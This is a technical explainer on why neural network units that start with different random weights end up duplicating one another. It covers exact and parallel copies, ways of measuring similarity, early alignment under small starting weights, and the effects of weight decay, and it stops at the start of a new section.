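# Redundant neurons in neural networks: why differently initialised units come to do the same job

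## What counts as a redundant unit

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple elements called units, or neurons. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the result on. A unit is redundant when the rest of its layer already supplies what it contributes. Before training, each unit has different random weights. After training, many networks contain units that do almost the same job (informally called copycats by some), and a wide layer can contain clusters of them. These units use memory and computation, and they make it harder to explain a network by studying its neurons one at a time. "Redundant" covers several properties, and a pair of units can have one without the others.

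### A two-layer network and its training

The smallest network in which the question arises has a single layer of units between input and output. It has two sets of weights, hence the usual name "two-layer network", and it computes

f(x) = Σₖ aₖ σ(wₖ·x + bₖ)

Here x is the input, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and k runs over the units. The vector wₖ holds the incoming weights of unit k, aₖ is its outgoing weight, and bₖ is its bias, a number that shifts the weighted sum. The number of units is the width of the layer. The function σ is the activation function, and its value for a given input is the unit's activation. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive sums unchanged. An older choice is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to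 1.

Training starts from n examples, each an input xᵢ together with the output yᵢ that the network should give for it. A loss function condenses the errors on all the examples into one number. With squared error, that number is

L = (1/2n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent lowers the loss L in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which measures how L would change with a small change in each weight, and then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces L. Most practical training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples.

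### Why equal units stay equal

Write rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ for the residual, the network's current error on example i, and σ′ for the slope of σ. The gradients for unit k are then

∂L/∂aₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ σ(wₖ·xᵢ + bₖ)

∂L/∂wₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ aₖ σ′(wₖ·xᵢ + bₖ) xᵢ

∂L/∂bₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ aₖ σ′(wₖ·xᵢ + bₖ)

The residuals are the same in every unit's gradient formulas, and the only quantities specific to unit k are aₖ, wₖ and bₖ. Two units with the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights therefore have the same gradients. Each update changes both units by the same amount, so they stay identical throughout training, whatever the data, even if making them different would lower the loss.

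For two units to stay identical during training, their outgoing weights must match as well as their incoming weights and biases. Suppose two units have the same incoming weights and biases, but their outgoing weights are a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 3. The gradient for w₂ is then three times the gradient for w₁, so the units separate at the first step unless the gradient is zero.

Training on random batches doesn't separate two equal units, since both get the same batch. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) proved that equal units stay equal for any batch size and learning rate, in networks of any depth. The region of weight space where the two units are equal is an invariant set, which gradient training cannot leave once it is exactly inside. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to momentum and Adam, refinements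 of gradient descent that keep running averages of past gradients, provided those averages also start out equal. It lists weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, as a possible exception, but this can only matter for the broader family of clones in its theorem, whose individual weights may differ. If two units have fully equal weights, weight decay shrinks both equally, so they stay equal. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step, does separate them, because one copy can be off while the other is on.

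The standard reason for starting from random weights is to keep the units in a layer from all behaving the same way. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning describes the extreme case, in which all the weights of a layer start out identical and the layer behaves as if it had only one unit. Its chapter *Numerical Stability and Initialization* gives random initial weights as the remedy. They break the layer's permutation symmetry, which means that swapping two units, along with all their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged.

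Random initialisation ought to settle the matter. If the weights come from a continuous distribution, the probability that two units start out exactly equal is zero. Nor can gradient descent easily make them equal later. In the idealised version with infinitely small steps and a smooth activation function, two different units can approach each other without limit but cannot become exactly equal in any finite time. (If they did, the same equations run backwards would have to separate two equal units, and the argument above rules that out as well.)

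Jiang (2019), in *Why Learning of Large-Scale Neural Networks Behaves Like Convex Optimization*, went further and conjectured that training hardly ever produces new duplicates. He reasoned that when two units become one, the network has less freedom, which generally means a higher loss. This argument is weak for a network with many more units than the task requires, because having less freedom may not raise its loss at all. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, leans the other way. Although weight settings with redundant units make up a vanishing fraction of all possible settings, training does not pick settings at random and may well favour the simpler ones. So far the evidence is against Jiang, at least for near-copies. In trained image classifiers, Chen and colleagues found large clusters of units that had started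 out different but whose incoming and outgoing weights had become nearly identical during training.

### From exact copies to removable units

Two units in a layer are exact copies, the strictest kind of redundancy, if they have equal incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights. Jiang calls two neurons duplicated only if all of these match. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) requires only equal incoming weights and biases, along with some conditions that keep the outgoing weights from cancelling. This looser definition is the natural one for describing what a network computes at a given moment. Units with equal incoming weights and biases have equal activations on every input, so a single unit can replace the whole group if its outgoing weight is the sum of theirs, whatever the activation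 function. The stricter definition matters for training, because only full copies change identically as the network learns. Theiss and colleagues also describe a related case, the zero group, in which the outgoing weights add up to zero. Every unit in such a group can be strongly active while the group as a whole contributes nothing.

Parallel units have incoming weight vectors, biases included, that point the same way but may differ in length. With ReLU they merge exactly, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for every positive α. Take one unit with weighted sum z and outgoing weight 2, and another with weighted sum 2z and outgoing weight 3:

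2·ReLU(z) + 3·ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z) + 6·ReLU(z) = 8·ReLU(z)

One unit with outgoing weight 8 gives the same output as the two together on every input. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, give the general rule: if the first unit's incoming vector is α times the second's, the merged unit keeps the second's incoming weights and has outgoing weight αa₁ + a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the original outgoing weights. The bias must scale by the same factor, so ReLU(x − 1) can merge with ReLU(2x − 2) but not with ReLU(2x − 1), which becomes active at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1.

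Units that can be merged exactly now may not be mergeable after further training. In the example with outgoing weights 2 and 3, the gradient for the second unit's incoming weights is 1.5 times the first's, but its incoming vector is twice as long, so a step of gradient descent will usually turn the two vectors by different angles. They would stay parallel if the outgoing weights were also in the ratio 1 to 2.

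For tanh the merging rule is only approximate. Near zero tanh is almost a straight line, so tanh(2z) is close to 2·tanh(z), but further out the curve flattens and the approximation fails. At z = 0.1, the sum 2·tanh(z) + 3·tanh(2z) is 0.791 and 8·tanh(z) is 0.797. At z = 1 the values are 4.42 and 6.09, and for large z they approach 5 and 8. Héctor Sussmann proved the exact conditions in 1992, and Farrugia-Roberts restates them. One can remove a unit from a tanh network of this kind without changing its function only if some unit has zero incoming or outgoing weights, or if two units have incoming weights and biases that are equal or exactly opposite. (Opposite units qualify because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).) Two units whose incoming vectors are parallel but differ in length don't meet these conditions.

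Near-duplicate units have almost the same activations on the data, whatever their weights. Suppose two pixels have the same brightness in every image in a data set. A unit connected only to the first pixel and a unit connected only to the second can agree on every image, even though their weight vectors have no nonzero entries in the same position. They no longer agree on a new image where the two pixels differ. Near-duplication therefore depends on both the network and the data set, whereas the weights alone are enough to show that two units are exact copies or parallel.

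A looser kind of redundancy doesn't require any two units to be similar. Suppose that on three inputs unit A has activations (1, 0, 0), unit B has (0, 1, 0) and unit C has (1, 1, 0). C is the sum of A and B, so deleting C and adding its outgoing weight to those of A and B leaves the output on these inputs unchanged. C's correlation with each of the other units is only 0.5. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2021) reserves the word "redundant" for this case, in which a unit's activations are a linear combination of the activations of other units in the layer.

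Finally, some units can be switched off without adjusting the rest of the network or significantly changing its output. Casper and colleagues call these prunable. Units that are redundant in the other senses are not always prunable. For example, deleting one of two exact copies halves the pair's joint contribution unless the remaining copy's outgoing weight is doubled.

Casper and colleagues construct cases in which units are redundant but not removable, or removable but not redundant. In one, a wide layer contains every unit of a narrow layer twice, with large outgoing weights that nearly cancel. If the original outgoing weight was 1, the two copies might have 50.5 and −49.5. Together they give the right output, and half of the layer is redundant in the linear sense, but removing either copy ruins the output. In another construction, the extra units have outgoing weights of zero and activations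 unrelated to anything else in the layer, so all of them can be deleted without effect even though none is a duplicate. The categories of redundancy therefore become progressively looser from exact copies to linear combinations (ignoring constant factors, and only roughly with tanh), but they don't determine whether a unit can be removed.

All these counts should exclude dead units. A ReLU unit with a very negative bias is dead if it outputs zero on every input. Its slope σ′ is then zero on every input too, so its incoming weights have zero gradient and, as Jiang notes, gradient descent cannot revive it. Any two dead units have identical activations, so a search for duplicates will list them unless it filters them out. Dead units and copies both reduce the network's capacity, but a dead unit has stopped learning, while a copy keeps learning in step with the unit it duplicates. Joudaki and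 colleagues therefore treat "frozen" and "cloned" units as two separate traps.

### Measuring similarity

Trained units are almost never exactly equal, so researchers need a measure of closeness and a threshold. Four measures come up repeatedly.

The cosine similarity of two weight vectors u and v is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for the same direction. It ignores length, which suits ReLU units. The bias should count as one more entry in the vector, since otherwise units that become active at different points look the same. A given positive cosine is stronger evidence of similarity when the vectors have more entries. Between two random directions, the cosine typically differs from zero by about 1/√d, where d is the number of entries. That is 1/3 for the nine weights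 of a 3×3 image filter and 1/30 for 900 weights, so a cosine of 0.6 could easily arise by chance with nine weights but practically never with 900.

Normalised weight distance is sensitive to length as well as direction. Chen and colleagues define it as

dist(u, v) = 2‖u − v‖² / (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)

The measure is 0 for equal vectors and 2 for perpendicular ones. They clustered units by their incoming and outgoing weights together, and counted two units as identical when the distance between them was within 10% of their norms, a demanding criterion for vectors with so many entries. They also replaced ReLU with GELU, a similar but smooth function, because ReLU's scaling symmetry would have complicated the search for copies.

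Correlating two units' activations measures redundancy without comparing their weights. One runs the network on a data set, records each unit's activation on every input, and computes the Pearson correlation coefficient for each pair of units. The result depends on the data set, and it is undefined for any pair that includes a dead unit, because a dead unit's activation is constant and so has no variance.

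These three measures can give quite different results for the same pair of ReLU units, as a few simple cases show. The pixels in the last row are the two that always have the same brightness, and the correlation in the third row assumes that the weighted sum is normally distributed around zero.

| Incoming weights of the two units | Cosine similarity | Normalised distance | Correlation of activations |
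|---|---|---|---|
| w and w | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| w and 2w | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| w and −w | −1 | 4 | about −0.47 |
| equal weights on two different pixels | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Effective rank measures redundancy across a whole layer instead of between two units. In a table of activations with one row per unit and one column per input, the rank is the number of linearly independent rows. An effective rank discounts directions along which the activations barely vary. There are several versions. Casper and colleagues count how many principal components, the directions of greatest variation, are needed to explain 95% of the variance. This detects the redundancy when C equals A plus B, which a pairwise comparison misses. But it does not identify repeated units, because a layer with ten groups of ten exact copies can have rank 10, and so can a layer of 100 units that are all different mixtures of the same ten signals.

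In real networks too, neurons with similar activations can have different weights. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that a surprising number of neurons in small language models seem to be duplicates when compared by their activations, but very few are literal duplicates when compared by their weights. One explanation the researchers consider is that these neurons respond alike to common features of text and differently to rare ones, so their activations correlate highly only because the common features dominate the data. Another is that each neuron computes the same feature with its own independent error, so the group together is more accurate than any single neuron.

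## How small starting weights align many units

When a network starts with small weights, the incoming weight vectors of many units turn towards a few shared directions in the first moments of training, before the loss falls much. Researchers call this early alignment, and it is the best-understood way for different units to become nearly alike. It is the earliest form of condensation, in which a layer's units gather into a few groups that each share nearly the same direction.

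### One equation for every unit

Take the two-layer ReLU network from the previous section and treat each bias as one more incoming weight, attached to an extra input that always equals 1. If every weight is about 0.001, each unit's term aₖ ReLU(wₖ·x) is about a millionth, so the network outputs practically nothing on any example. The residual rᵢ is then practically −yᵢ, which depends on the targets and not on the weights. With infinitely small steps, the gradient formulas become

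dwₖ/dt = aₖ D(wₖ)

daₖ/dt = wₖ·D(wₖ)

D(w) = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, summed over the examples with w·xᵢ > 0

Here t is training time. The vector D(w) is the sum of the inputs on which the unit is active, each multiplied by its target. It does not depend on any other unit, and two units that are active on the same training inputs have the same D, however much their weights differ.

As long as D stays constant, training adds only multiples of D to wₖ. The part of wₖ perpendicular to D doesn't change, while the part along D grows (for a positive aₖ), so the vector turns towards D as it gets longer. If δ is the angle between wₖ and D, then

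sin δ(t) = sin δ(0) · ‖wₖ(0)‖ / ‖wₖ(t)‖

A unit that starts 53° away from D and grows a hundredfold ends up less than half a degree away. D is constant only while the network's output is negligible, so the weights must start small enough to grow a hundredfold before they affect the loss. Weights that start near their final size can fit the data after turning only a little.

The equations for wₖ and aₖ also combine into one. For a unit with a positive outgoing weight, the ratio v = wₖ/aₖ obeys

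dv/dt = D(v) − (v·D(v)) v

This equation has no term specific to unit k, so units with positive outgoing weights differ only in where they start. Xu and colleagues argue more generally that all the units in a layer obey the same differential equation because of permutation symmetry. They conclude that if the equation has fewer stable points than the layer has units, some units must approach the same point.

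At a resting point of the equation, v has length 1 and points along D, so the length of the unit's incoming vector equals the size of its outgoing weight. Units that reach the same resting point share this ratio as well as a direction, which keeps them parallel in later training. Their incoming vectors can still differ in length, so the units are not exact copies.

### A worked example with two inputs

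Suppose the training set consists of the inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which lie at angles of 0° and 53.1°. Both have target 1, and the units have no bias. A unit is active on an input if its incoming vector is within 90° of that input, so the unit's starting angle determines D.

| Starting angle | Active on | Direction of D | Path of a unit with positive outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −36.9° to 90° | both inputs | 26.6° | turns towards 26.6° |
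| −90° to −36.9° | (1, 0) only | 0° | turns towards 0°, passes −36.9°, then heads for 26.6° |
| 90° to 143.1° | (0.6, 0.8) only | 53.1° | turns towards 53.1°, passes 90°, then heads for 26.6° |
| 143.1° to 270° | neither | none, since D = 0 | never moves |

Five units that start at −60°, −10°, 40°, 80° and 120° therefore all turn towards 26.6°, the direction of the sum (1.6, 0.8). The units that start at −60° and 120° are active on only one input at first, but turning towards that input makes them active on the other.

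A unit that starts anywhere in a range 126.9° wide, about 35% of the circle, never fires and never moves. Units with negative outgoing weights turn away from the inputs that activate them until they are active on neither input, and then stop. This assumes that each outgoing weight is at least as large in absolute value as the length of the unit's incoming weight vector. Otherwise the outgoing weight could change sign as the unit turns. Out of 1,000 units with random directions and signs, about 320 would gather at 26.6° and the rest would end up silent.

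The aligned units then grow together. A single ReLU unit with outgoing weight 1 and incoming weights (1, 0.5) outputs 1 on both inputs, and (1, 0.5) points at 26.6°, the same direction as the aligned units. The group can therefore fit the data without changing direction again or splitting up, and the finished network uses about 320 parallel units for a task that one unit could do.

### How many directions there can be

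Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, first derived this behaviour for general data sets. They divide the space of incoming vectors into sectors, each containing the vectors that are active on the same training inputs. D is constant within a sector, and the sector contains a resting direction only if D or its opposite lies inside it. In the example, the sector of units active only on (1, 0) has no resting direction, because those units are drawn towards 0°, which is outside the sector. The number of sectors is finite and depends on the data, not on the width of the network, and usually far fewer sectors have a resting direction.

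From this they concluded that, as the starting weights shrink towards zero, a two-layer ReLU network of any width learns one of finitely many functions determined by the training data. In one test they trained a network with 200 units on five points, at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with targets 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. With small starting weights the network usually produced the simplest curve through the points, made of straight segments, while with larger starting weights it produced an irregular curve.

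Their argument was partly heuristic and assumed infinitely small starting weights. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved a version for starting weights of finite size. Below a certain starting scale, all units that meet a mild condition either line up closely with one of the resting directions or go silent while their weights are still small. The condition mainly excludes units that start pointing almost exactly the wrong way, which can take arbitrarily long to turn. The main theorem also requires that the function governing the turning have no saddle points, but complex data sets can create them. The threshold for the starting scale doesn't depend on the width, so adding units doesn't prevent alignment. For general data, it is unclear how the threshold depends on the number of examples or the input dimension. Earlier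 analyses of particular data sets mostly found one or two resting directions, with four for a version of the exclusive-or problem.

Smooth activation functions follow a simpler rule. In experiments reported in *Towards Understanding the Condensation of Neural Networks at Initial Training*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found that the incoming vectors condensed early in training onto at most 2p directions, which form p lines through the origin. Here p is the multiplicity of the activation function, meaning the order of its lowest-order nonzero derivative at the origin. Tanh, the sigmoid and GELU all have a nonzero slope there, so p = 1. The function x·tanh(x) behaves like x² near zero and has p = 2, and x²·tanh(x) has p = 3.

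For p = 1, tiny weights keep every weighted sum close to zero, so the slope σ′ is nearly the same for every unit and input. D is then a fixed multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ over all the examples, whatever the unit's direction, so the only resting directions are those of this vector and its opposite. With tanh, no unit in the two-input example would be dead, and all the units would gather on the line through 26.6° and 206.6°.

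Zhou and colleagues support the limit of 2p with a leading-order analysis for p = 1 with inputs of any dimension, and for any p with one-dimensional inputs. When p is greater than 1 and the inputs have more than one dimension, the limit is a conjecture based on experiments, because proving it would require counting the solutions of a complicated polynomial system. The experiments included six-layer networks and an image classifier whose fully connected layers had unusually small starting weights. The limit applies only to the initial stage of training, which they defined in practice as the time before the loss falls to 70% of its starting value.

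### When alignment prevents a good fit

Alignment can remove units that the network needs later. Boursier and Flammarion constructed a case with three training points, roughly at x = −1, 0 and 1, with high targets at the ends and a low one in the middle. Suppose the targets are 1, 0.1 and 1. Two units fit these points exactly:

f(x) = ReLU(0.1 − 0.9x) + ReLU(x)

However, training from small starting weights doesn't find this solution. All the units that have positive outgoing weights and are active on at least one of the points turn towards a single direction and grow as if they were one unit. Together they produce the best straight-line fit, here a horizontal line at height 0.7, which is too low at both ends and too high in the middle.

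A small additional unit with a positive outgoing weight could still reduce the loss if it were active at only one end, but alignment has left no such unit. Each unit with a negative outgoing weight subtracts a function that is straight or bends upwards, which never reduces the loss for this pattern of errors. Boursier and Flammarion proved that if the starting scale is below a threshold set by the data, the network converges to the straight-line fit at every width, even in the limit of infinitely many units. In a simulation with similar points, the network was close to the line after about 6,500 steps and still on it after two million.

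This result is compatible with theorems that very wide networks reach zero training loss, because those theorems assume a smooth activation function or infinitely many data points, and they rely on units continuing to cover all directions. With ReLU and a finite data set, early alignment can destroy that coverage. The three-point example was constructed deliberately, but the proof also covers a range of nearby inputs and targets.

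### More groups form as training proceeds

In most tasks the first groups are not enough to fit the target, and new ones form. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 100 ReLU units, trained on evenly spaced points between −1 and 1. The target function is a sum of four ReLU terms with different slopes and bends. The initial weights have a standard deviation of 1/10,000. The active units first gather in a few directions, then spread to more directions as training continues. The dead units never change direction.

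The increase follows from the equation for D. Once the first group has grown, the network's output is no longer negligible, so the residuals are no longer just the negatives of the targets. D is computed from these new residuals and can point in a new direction. Units that are still tiny then turn towards that direction, while those that have already grown turn more slowly. The order in which groups grow depends on the length of D, because the logarithm of a unit's length increases at a rate proportional to the length of D.

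Maennel and colleagues also concluded that any function a wide network reaches from infinitely small weights could be reached by a network built one unit at a time. They tested a greedy procedure of this kind on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. It was about as accurate as ordinary training when there were many training examples, but clearly less accurate when there were fewer. Building a network one unit at a time therefore only approximates ordinary training when the starting weights are small but not infinitely small.

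Work from 2025 extends this picture to later stages of training and to deeper networks. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, studied plateaus near saddle points, where the gradient almost vanishes although the loss can still fall. Some units there have incoming and outgoing weights close to zero. Kumar and Haupt proved that these weights stay small for a long time but settle on particular directions, much as all the weights do at the start. In simulations, they also observed, but did not prove, that training then left the plateau, switched on a new subset of units and approached another plateau. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) likens the process to an algorithm that alternates between finding new units to add and refitting the weights of the mixture, with each condensed group acting as a single unit.

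The size of a group makes little difference to what it computes. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) describes how units that start out active on the same inputs align and grow in the same directions throughout training, provided the training inputs are at right angles to one another. The sum of the units' squared lengths equals the squared length that a single such unit would reach, so adding units to a group only divides the same computation among more of them.

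### How small the starting weights must be

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, worked out where the boundary lies as the width m goes to infinity. Their network has outgoing weights with standard deviation β₁, incoming weights with standard deviation β₂, and an output divided by a factor α. Two exponents describe how these quantities change with width:

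β₁β₂/α ≈ m^(−γ)

β₁/β₂ ≈ m^(−γ′)

The first exponent, γ, measures how small each unit's initial contribution is. The second, γ′, measures how small the outgoing weights are relative to the incoming ones. Luo and colleagues distinguish three regimes according to the relative change in the incoming weights, meaning the distance they travel during training divided by their starting size:

- In the linear regime, with γ < 1 or γ′ > γ − 1, the relative change goes to zero as the width grows. The units keep essentially their random starting directions.
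- In the condensed regime, with γ > 1 and γ′ < γ − 1, the relative change goes to infinity.
- On the boundary between them, the critical regime, it stays finite but does not vanish.

A rough calculation explains the boundary at γ = 1. If m units each contribute about m^(−γ), the largest output near the starting weights is about m^(1−γ). When γ is below 1, small adjustments to the weights are therefore enough to fit targets of ordinary size. When γ is above 1, this output shrinks to zero as the network gets wider, so some of the weights must grow by a large factor. The condition on γ′ covers the case where growth in the outgoing weights alone is enough and the incoming vectors hardly turn.

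Luo and colleagues proved the statements about relative change in the linear and condensed regimes. The evidence that units gather in separate directions in the condensed regime is experimental, and comes from MNIST and from a problem with four training points at widths of up to a million units.

Papers on this subject also use γ for a different exponent, the one in the standard deviation of a single layer's weights. Call that one s. If both layers start with standard deviation m^(−s) and there is no extra output scaling, then γ = 2s and γ′ = 0, so condensation requires s > 1/2. Common schemes for choosing starting weights are close to this boundary:

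| Scheme | Outgoing weights | Incoming weights | γ | γ′ | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier | about √(2/m) | about √(2/m) | 1 | 0 | boundary |
| LeCun | √(1/m) | √(1/d) | 1/2 | 1/2 | linear |
| He | √(2/m) | √(2/d) | 1/2 | 1/2 | linear |
| 100-unit experiment | 1/m² | 1/m² | 4 | 0 | condensed |

The LeCun and He schemes are on the linear side because they scale the incoming weights according to the input dimension d, which stays fixed as the layer gets wider. In a deep network, most layers take their input from another wide layer, so these schemes also give s = 1/2 there.

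In a layer with 100 units, s = 1/2 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, a thousand times the value in the 100-unit experiment. As Xu and colleagues warn, changing the width while keeping the standard deviation fixed also changes s. For example, a standard deviation of 0.02 corresponds to s = 0.85 at width 100 but only 0.42 at width 10,000.

Ordinary training therefore starts near the boundary or on its linear side, where theory predicts weak early alignment or none. The prediction isn't exact for real networks, because the boundary is sharp only at infinite width. Duplicates in a network with standard starting weights are poor evidence of early alignment, because other factors, such as dropout, can cause condensation from larger starting weights. Slow training also discourages the use of very small weights, which must grow for a long time before the loss falls.

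### Experiments on Transformers

The Transformer is the architecture behind current language models. It alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with feed-forward layers of ordinary units. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked whether the scale of the starting weights affects what small Transformers learn. The network received a number followed by two symbols and had to apply the two matching operations in turn. The symbol 1 meant add 5, 2 meant add 1, 3 meant subtract 2 and 4 meant subtract 8.

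Of the 16 possible pairs, 14 had correct answers in the training data. The pair (3, 4) had a deliberately wrong one, subtracting 6 instead of 10, and the pair (4, 3) was missing. After training, the researchers tested the network on (4, 3). Given the number 50, a network that had learned the individual operations would answer 40, while one that treated (4, 3) the same as (3, 4) would answer 44.

Small starting weights favoured composing the operations, while larger ones favoured the mirror-image answer. With still larger weights, deep networks did poorly even on pairs from the training data. A version of the language model GPT-2 showed a similar trend on the pair left out of training. In the small Transformers that composed the operations, the rows of the first layer's query matrix, which helps determine how strongly each position draws on the others, had condensed into a few directions.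 This had not happened in the networks that gave the mirror-image answer. The word embeddings, the vectors that represent the input symbols, did not condense in either case.

Changing the starting scale changes the answer, at least on this task. This doesn't show that condensation causes the better answer, because the starting scale affects both. Separating their effects would require changing the amount of condensation while keeping the starting scale fixed, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues present the link as a hypothesis, in which a network that starts with little capacity fits the data most easily by learning four operations instead of many separate pairs. Xu and colleagues likewise describe a strong correlation.

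Networks with small starting weights also did better on three language and reasoning benchmarks, SCAN, COGS and PrOntoQA. But those networks had stronger weight decay as well, so the tests can't isolate the effect of the starting scale. A follow-up, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025), again found that small starting weights and stronger weight decay favoured solutions that handle new combinations. Its analysis of internal mechanisms covered only synthetic data and smaller models.

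In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) trained small Transformers on a similar task, combining random permutations. Without weight decay, accuracy on new combinations was at chance level for every starting scale. With suitable weight decay, it was highest at moderate scales. All 12 runs reached at least 84% at 1.1 times the standard scale, while only 8 of 12 exceeded 50% at half the standard scale. An index of how condensed the attention weights were did not rise or fall steadily with accuracy. These results are evidence against the simple rule that smaller starting weights and more condensation are always better. They don't test the condensed regime directly, because a multiplier of 0.5 only halves the standard deviation, whereas going from s = 1/2 to s = 1 in a layer with 64 inputs divides it by 8.

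Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, made that larger change in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. With a standard architecture, going from s = 1/2 to s = 1 lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a 0.1-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.003 in the largest. They traced the shrinking gain to a small constant in the normalisation step, which swamps the signal when the weights are tiny, and to attention's tendency to concentrate on the first word fragment of a text, which small starting weights made worse. After they corrected both, the gain persisted in larger models, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 22.5 to 25.0. Values of s above 1 raised the loss, because each layer then changed its input too little early in training.

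The weights also developed differently in the two settings. With s = 1, rows of the weight matrices formed clear groups early in training, which then gradually weakened. The stable rank, a measure of how many directions a matrix uses substantially, fell steeply and then rose again. With s = 1/2, this early phase did not occur. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) offers a two-stage theory of Transformer training that also begins with condensation, but in its second stage the rank collapses instead of recovering.

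These measurements are limited evidence about duplicate units. Hang and colleagues' similarity maps show the first layer's query matrix and the output matrix of its feed-forward part. Neither contains the incoming weights of the feed-forward units, so similar rows do not necessarily correspond to units that compute the same function. The groups of similar rows also weaken during training, so strong early alignment in a language model does not imply that the finished model contains many duplicates.

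## How weight decay and dropout draw units together

With ordinary starting weights, the units of a wide layer can fit the data while barely changing direction, so early alignment is weak or absent. Weight decay and dropout, which practitioners use to improve accuracy on new data, can still draw the units together later. Weight decay penalises parallel units less than units that point in different directions, but it penalises one large unit as much as many small parallel ones. Dropout penalises many small copies less than one large unit.

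### What weight decay rewards

For plain gradient descent, weight decay amounts to adding a penalty to the loss. In the two-layer ReLU network the penalty is

(λ/2) Σₖ (aₖ² + ‖wₖ‖²)

where λ sets the strength of the decay and wₖ again includes the bias. Suppose a unit has outgoing weight 8 and an incoming vector of length 2. Leaving out the factor λ, it costs (64 + 4)/2 = 34. Halving the outgoing weight and doubling the incoming vector leaves the unit's contribution to the output unchanged, but the cost falls to (16 + 16)/2 = 16. No other split is cheaper.

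In general the penalty is lowest when |a| = ‖w‖, and it then equals |a|‖w‖. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) states this as the neural balance theorem: at a minimum of the penalised loss, the incoming and outgoing weights of every ReLU unit have equal norms. The penalty on a balanced unit is therefore ‖v‖, the length of its contribution vector v = a·w.

If two units are active on the same training inputs, their joint output there is (v₁ + v₂)·x, so only the sum of their contribution vectors affects the training error. Take two units with positive outgoing weights and contribution vectors (3, 0) and (0, 4). Their weight decay penalty is the sum of the vectors' lengths, 3 + 4 = 7. If both vectors turn to point along (3, 4) and their sum stays the same, the penalty falls to 5. For example, they could become (1.2, 1.6) and (1.8, 2.4), with lengths 2 and 3. The outputs on the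 training inputs don't change, but outputs on other inputs can. On the new input (1, −1), the original pair gives 3 and the aligned pair gives 0.

This is the triangle inequality: the lengths of two vectors add up to at least the length of their sum, with equality only when the vectors point the same way. The saving from aligning two equally long vectors shrinks quickly as the angle between them narrows, from 29% of their penalty at 90° to only 0.4% at 10°. The outgoing weights must also have the same sign. If their signs differ, the units' combined contribution can be positive on some inputs and negative on others, which no single ReLU unit can reproduce.

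One unit with contribution vector (3, 4) also has a penalty of 5, and so do fifty parallel units whose vectors add up to (3, 4). *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) shows that parallel units of the same sign can merge gradually into one while the penalised loss stays constant. *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (2023) translates the training problem into an equivalent convex one and shows that any two optimal networks matching the same convex solution differ only in the order of their units and in how they split contributions among parallel units. Networks in which most units have zero weights can therefore reach the lowest penalised loss, as can networks full of parallel units.

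Other penalties do discourage copies. Suppose each entry of a contribution vector adds the square root of its size to the penalty. One unit contributing 4 through a single input then adds 2, while four copies contributing 1 each add 4 in total. *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) studies penalties of this kind, with exponents below 1.

The result also depends on which weights the penalty covers. If it leaves out the biases, two ReLU units with a single input and the same slope incur the same penalty whether or not they bend at the same point, so the penalty doesn't draw their bends together. If it covers only the outgoing weights, a ReLU network can avoid it almost entirely by making the incoming weights very large and the outgoing weights very small, and the penalty then has little effect on the units' directions or their number.

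Suppose instead that every incoming vector has a fixed length of 1 and the penalty is the sum of the squared outgoing weights. The perpendicular pair from the example has a penalty of 9 + 16 = 25. Merging the pair into a single unit along (3, 4) requires an outgoing weight of 5, so the penalty is still 25. Two equal copies of that unit, each with outgoing weight 2.5, have a penalty of only 12.5, so this penalty favours copies. Something similar can happen even when weight decay also applies to the incoming weights. A threshold unit's output depends only on the sign of its weighted sum, so the length of its incoming vector has no effect. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) proves that weight decay on all the weights of a threshold network reduces to a penalty on the last layer's outgoing weights.

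### How shrinking weights come to turn

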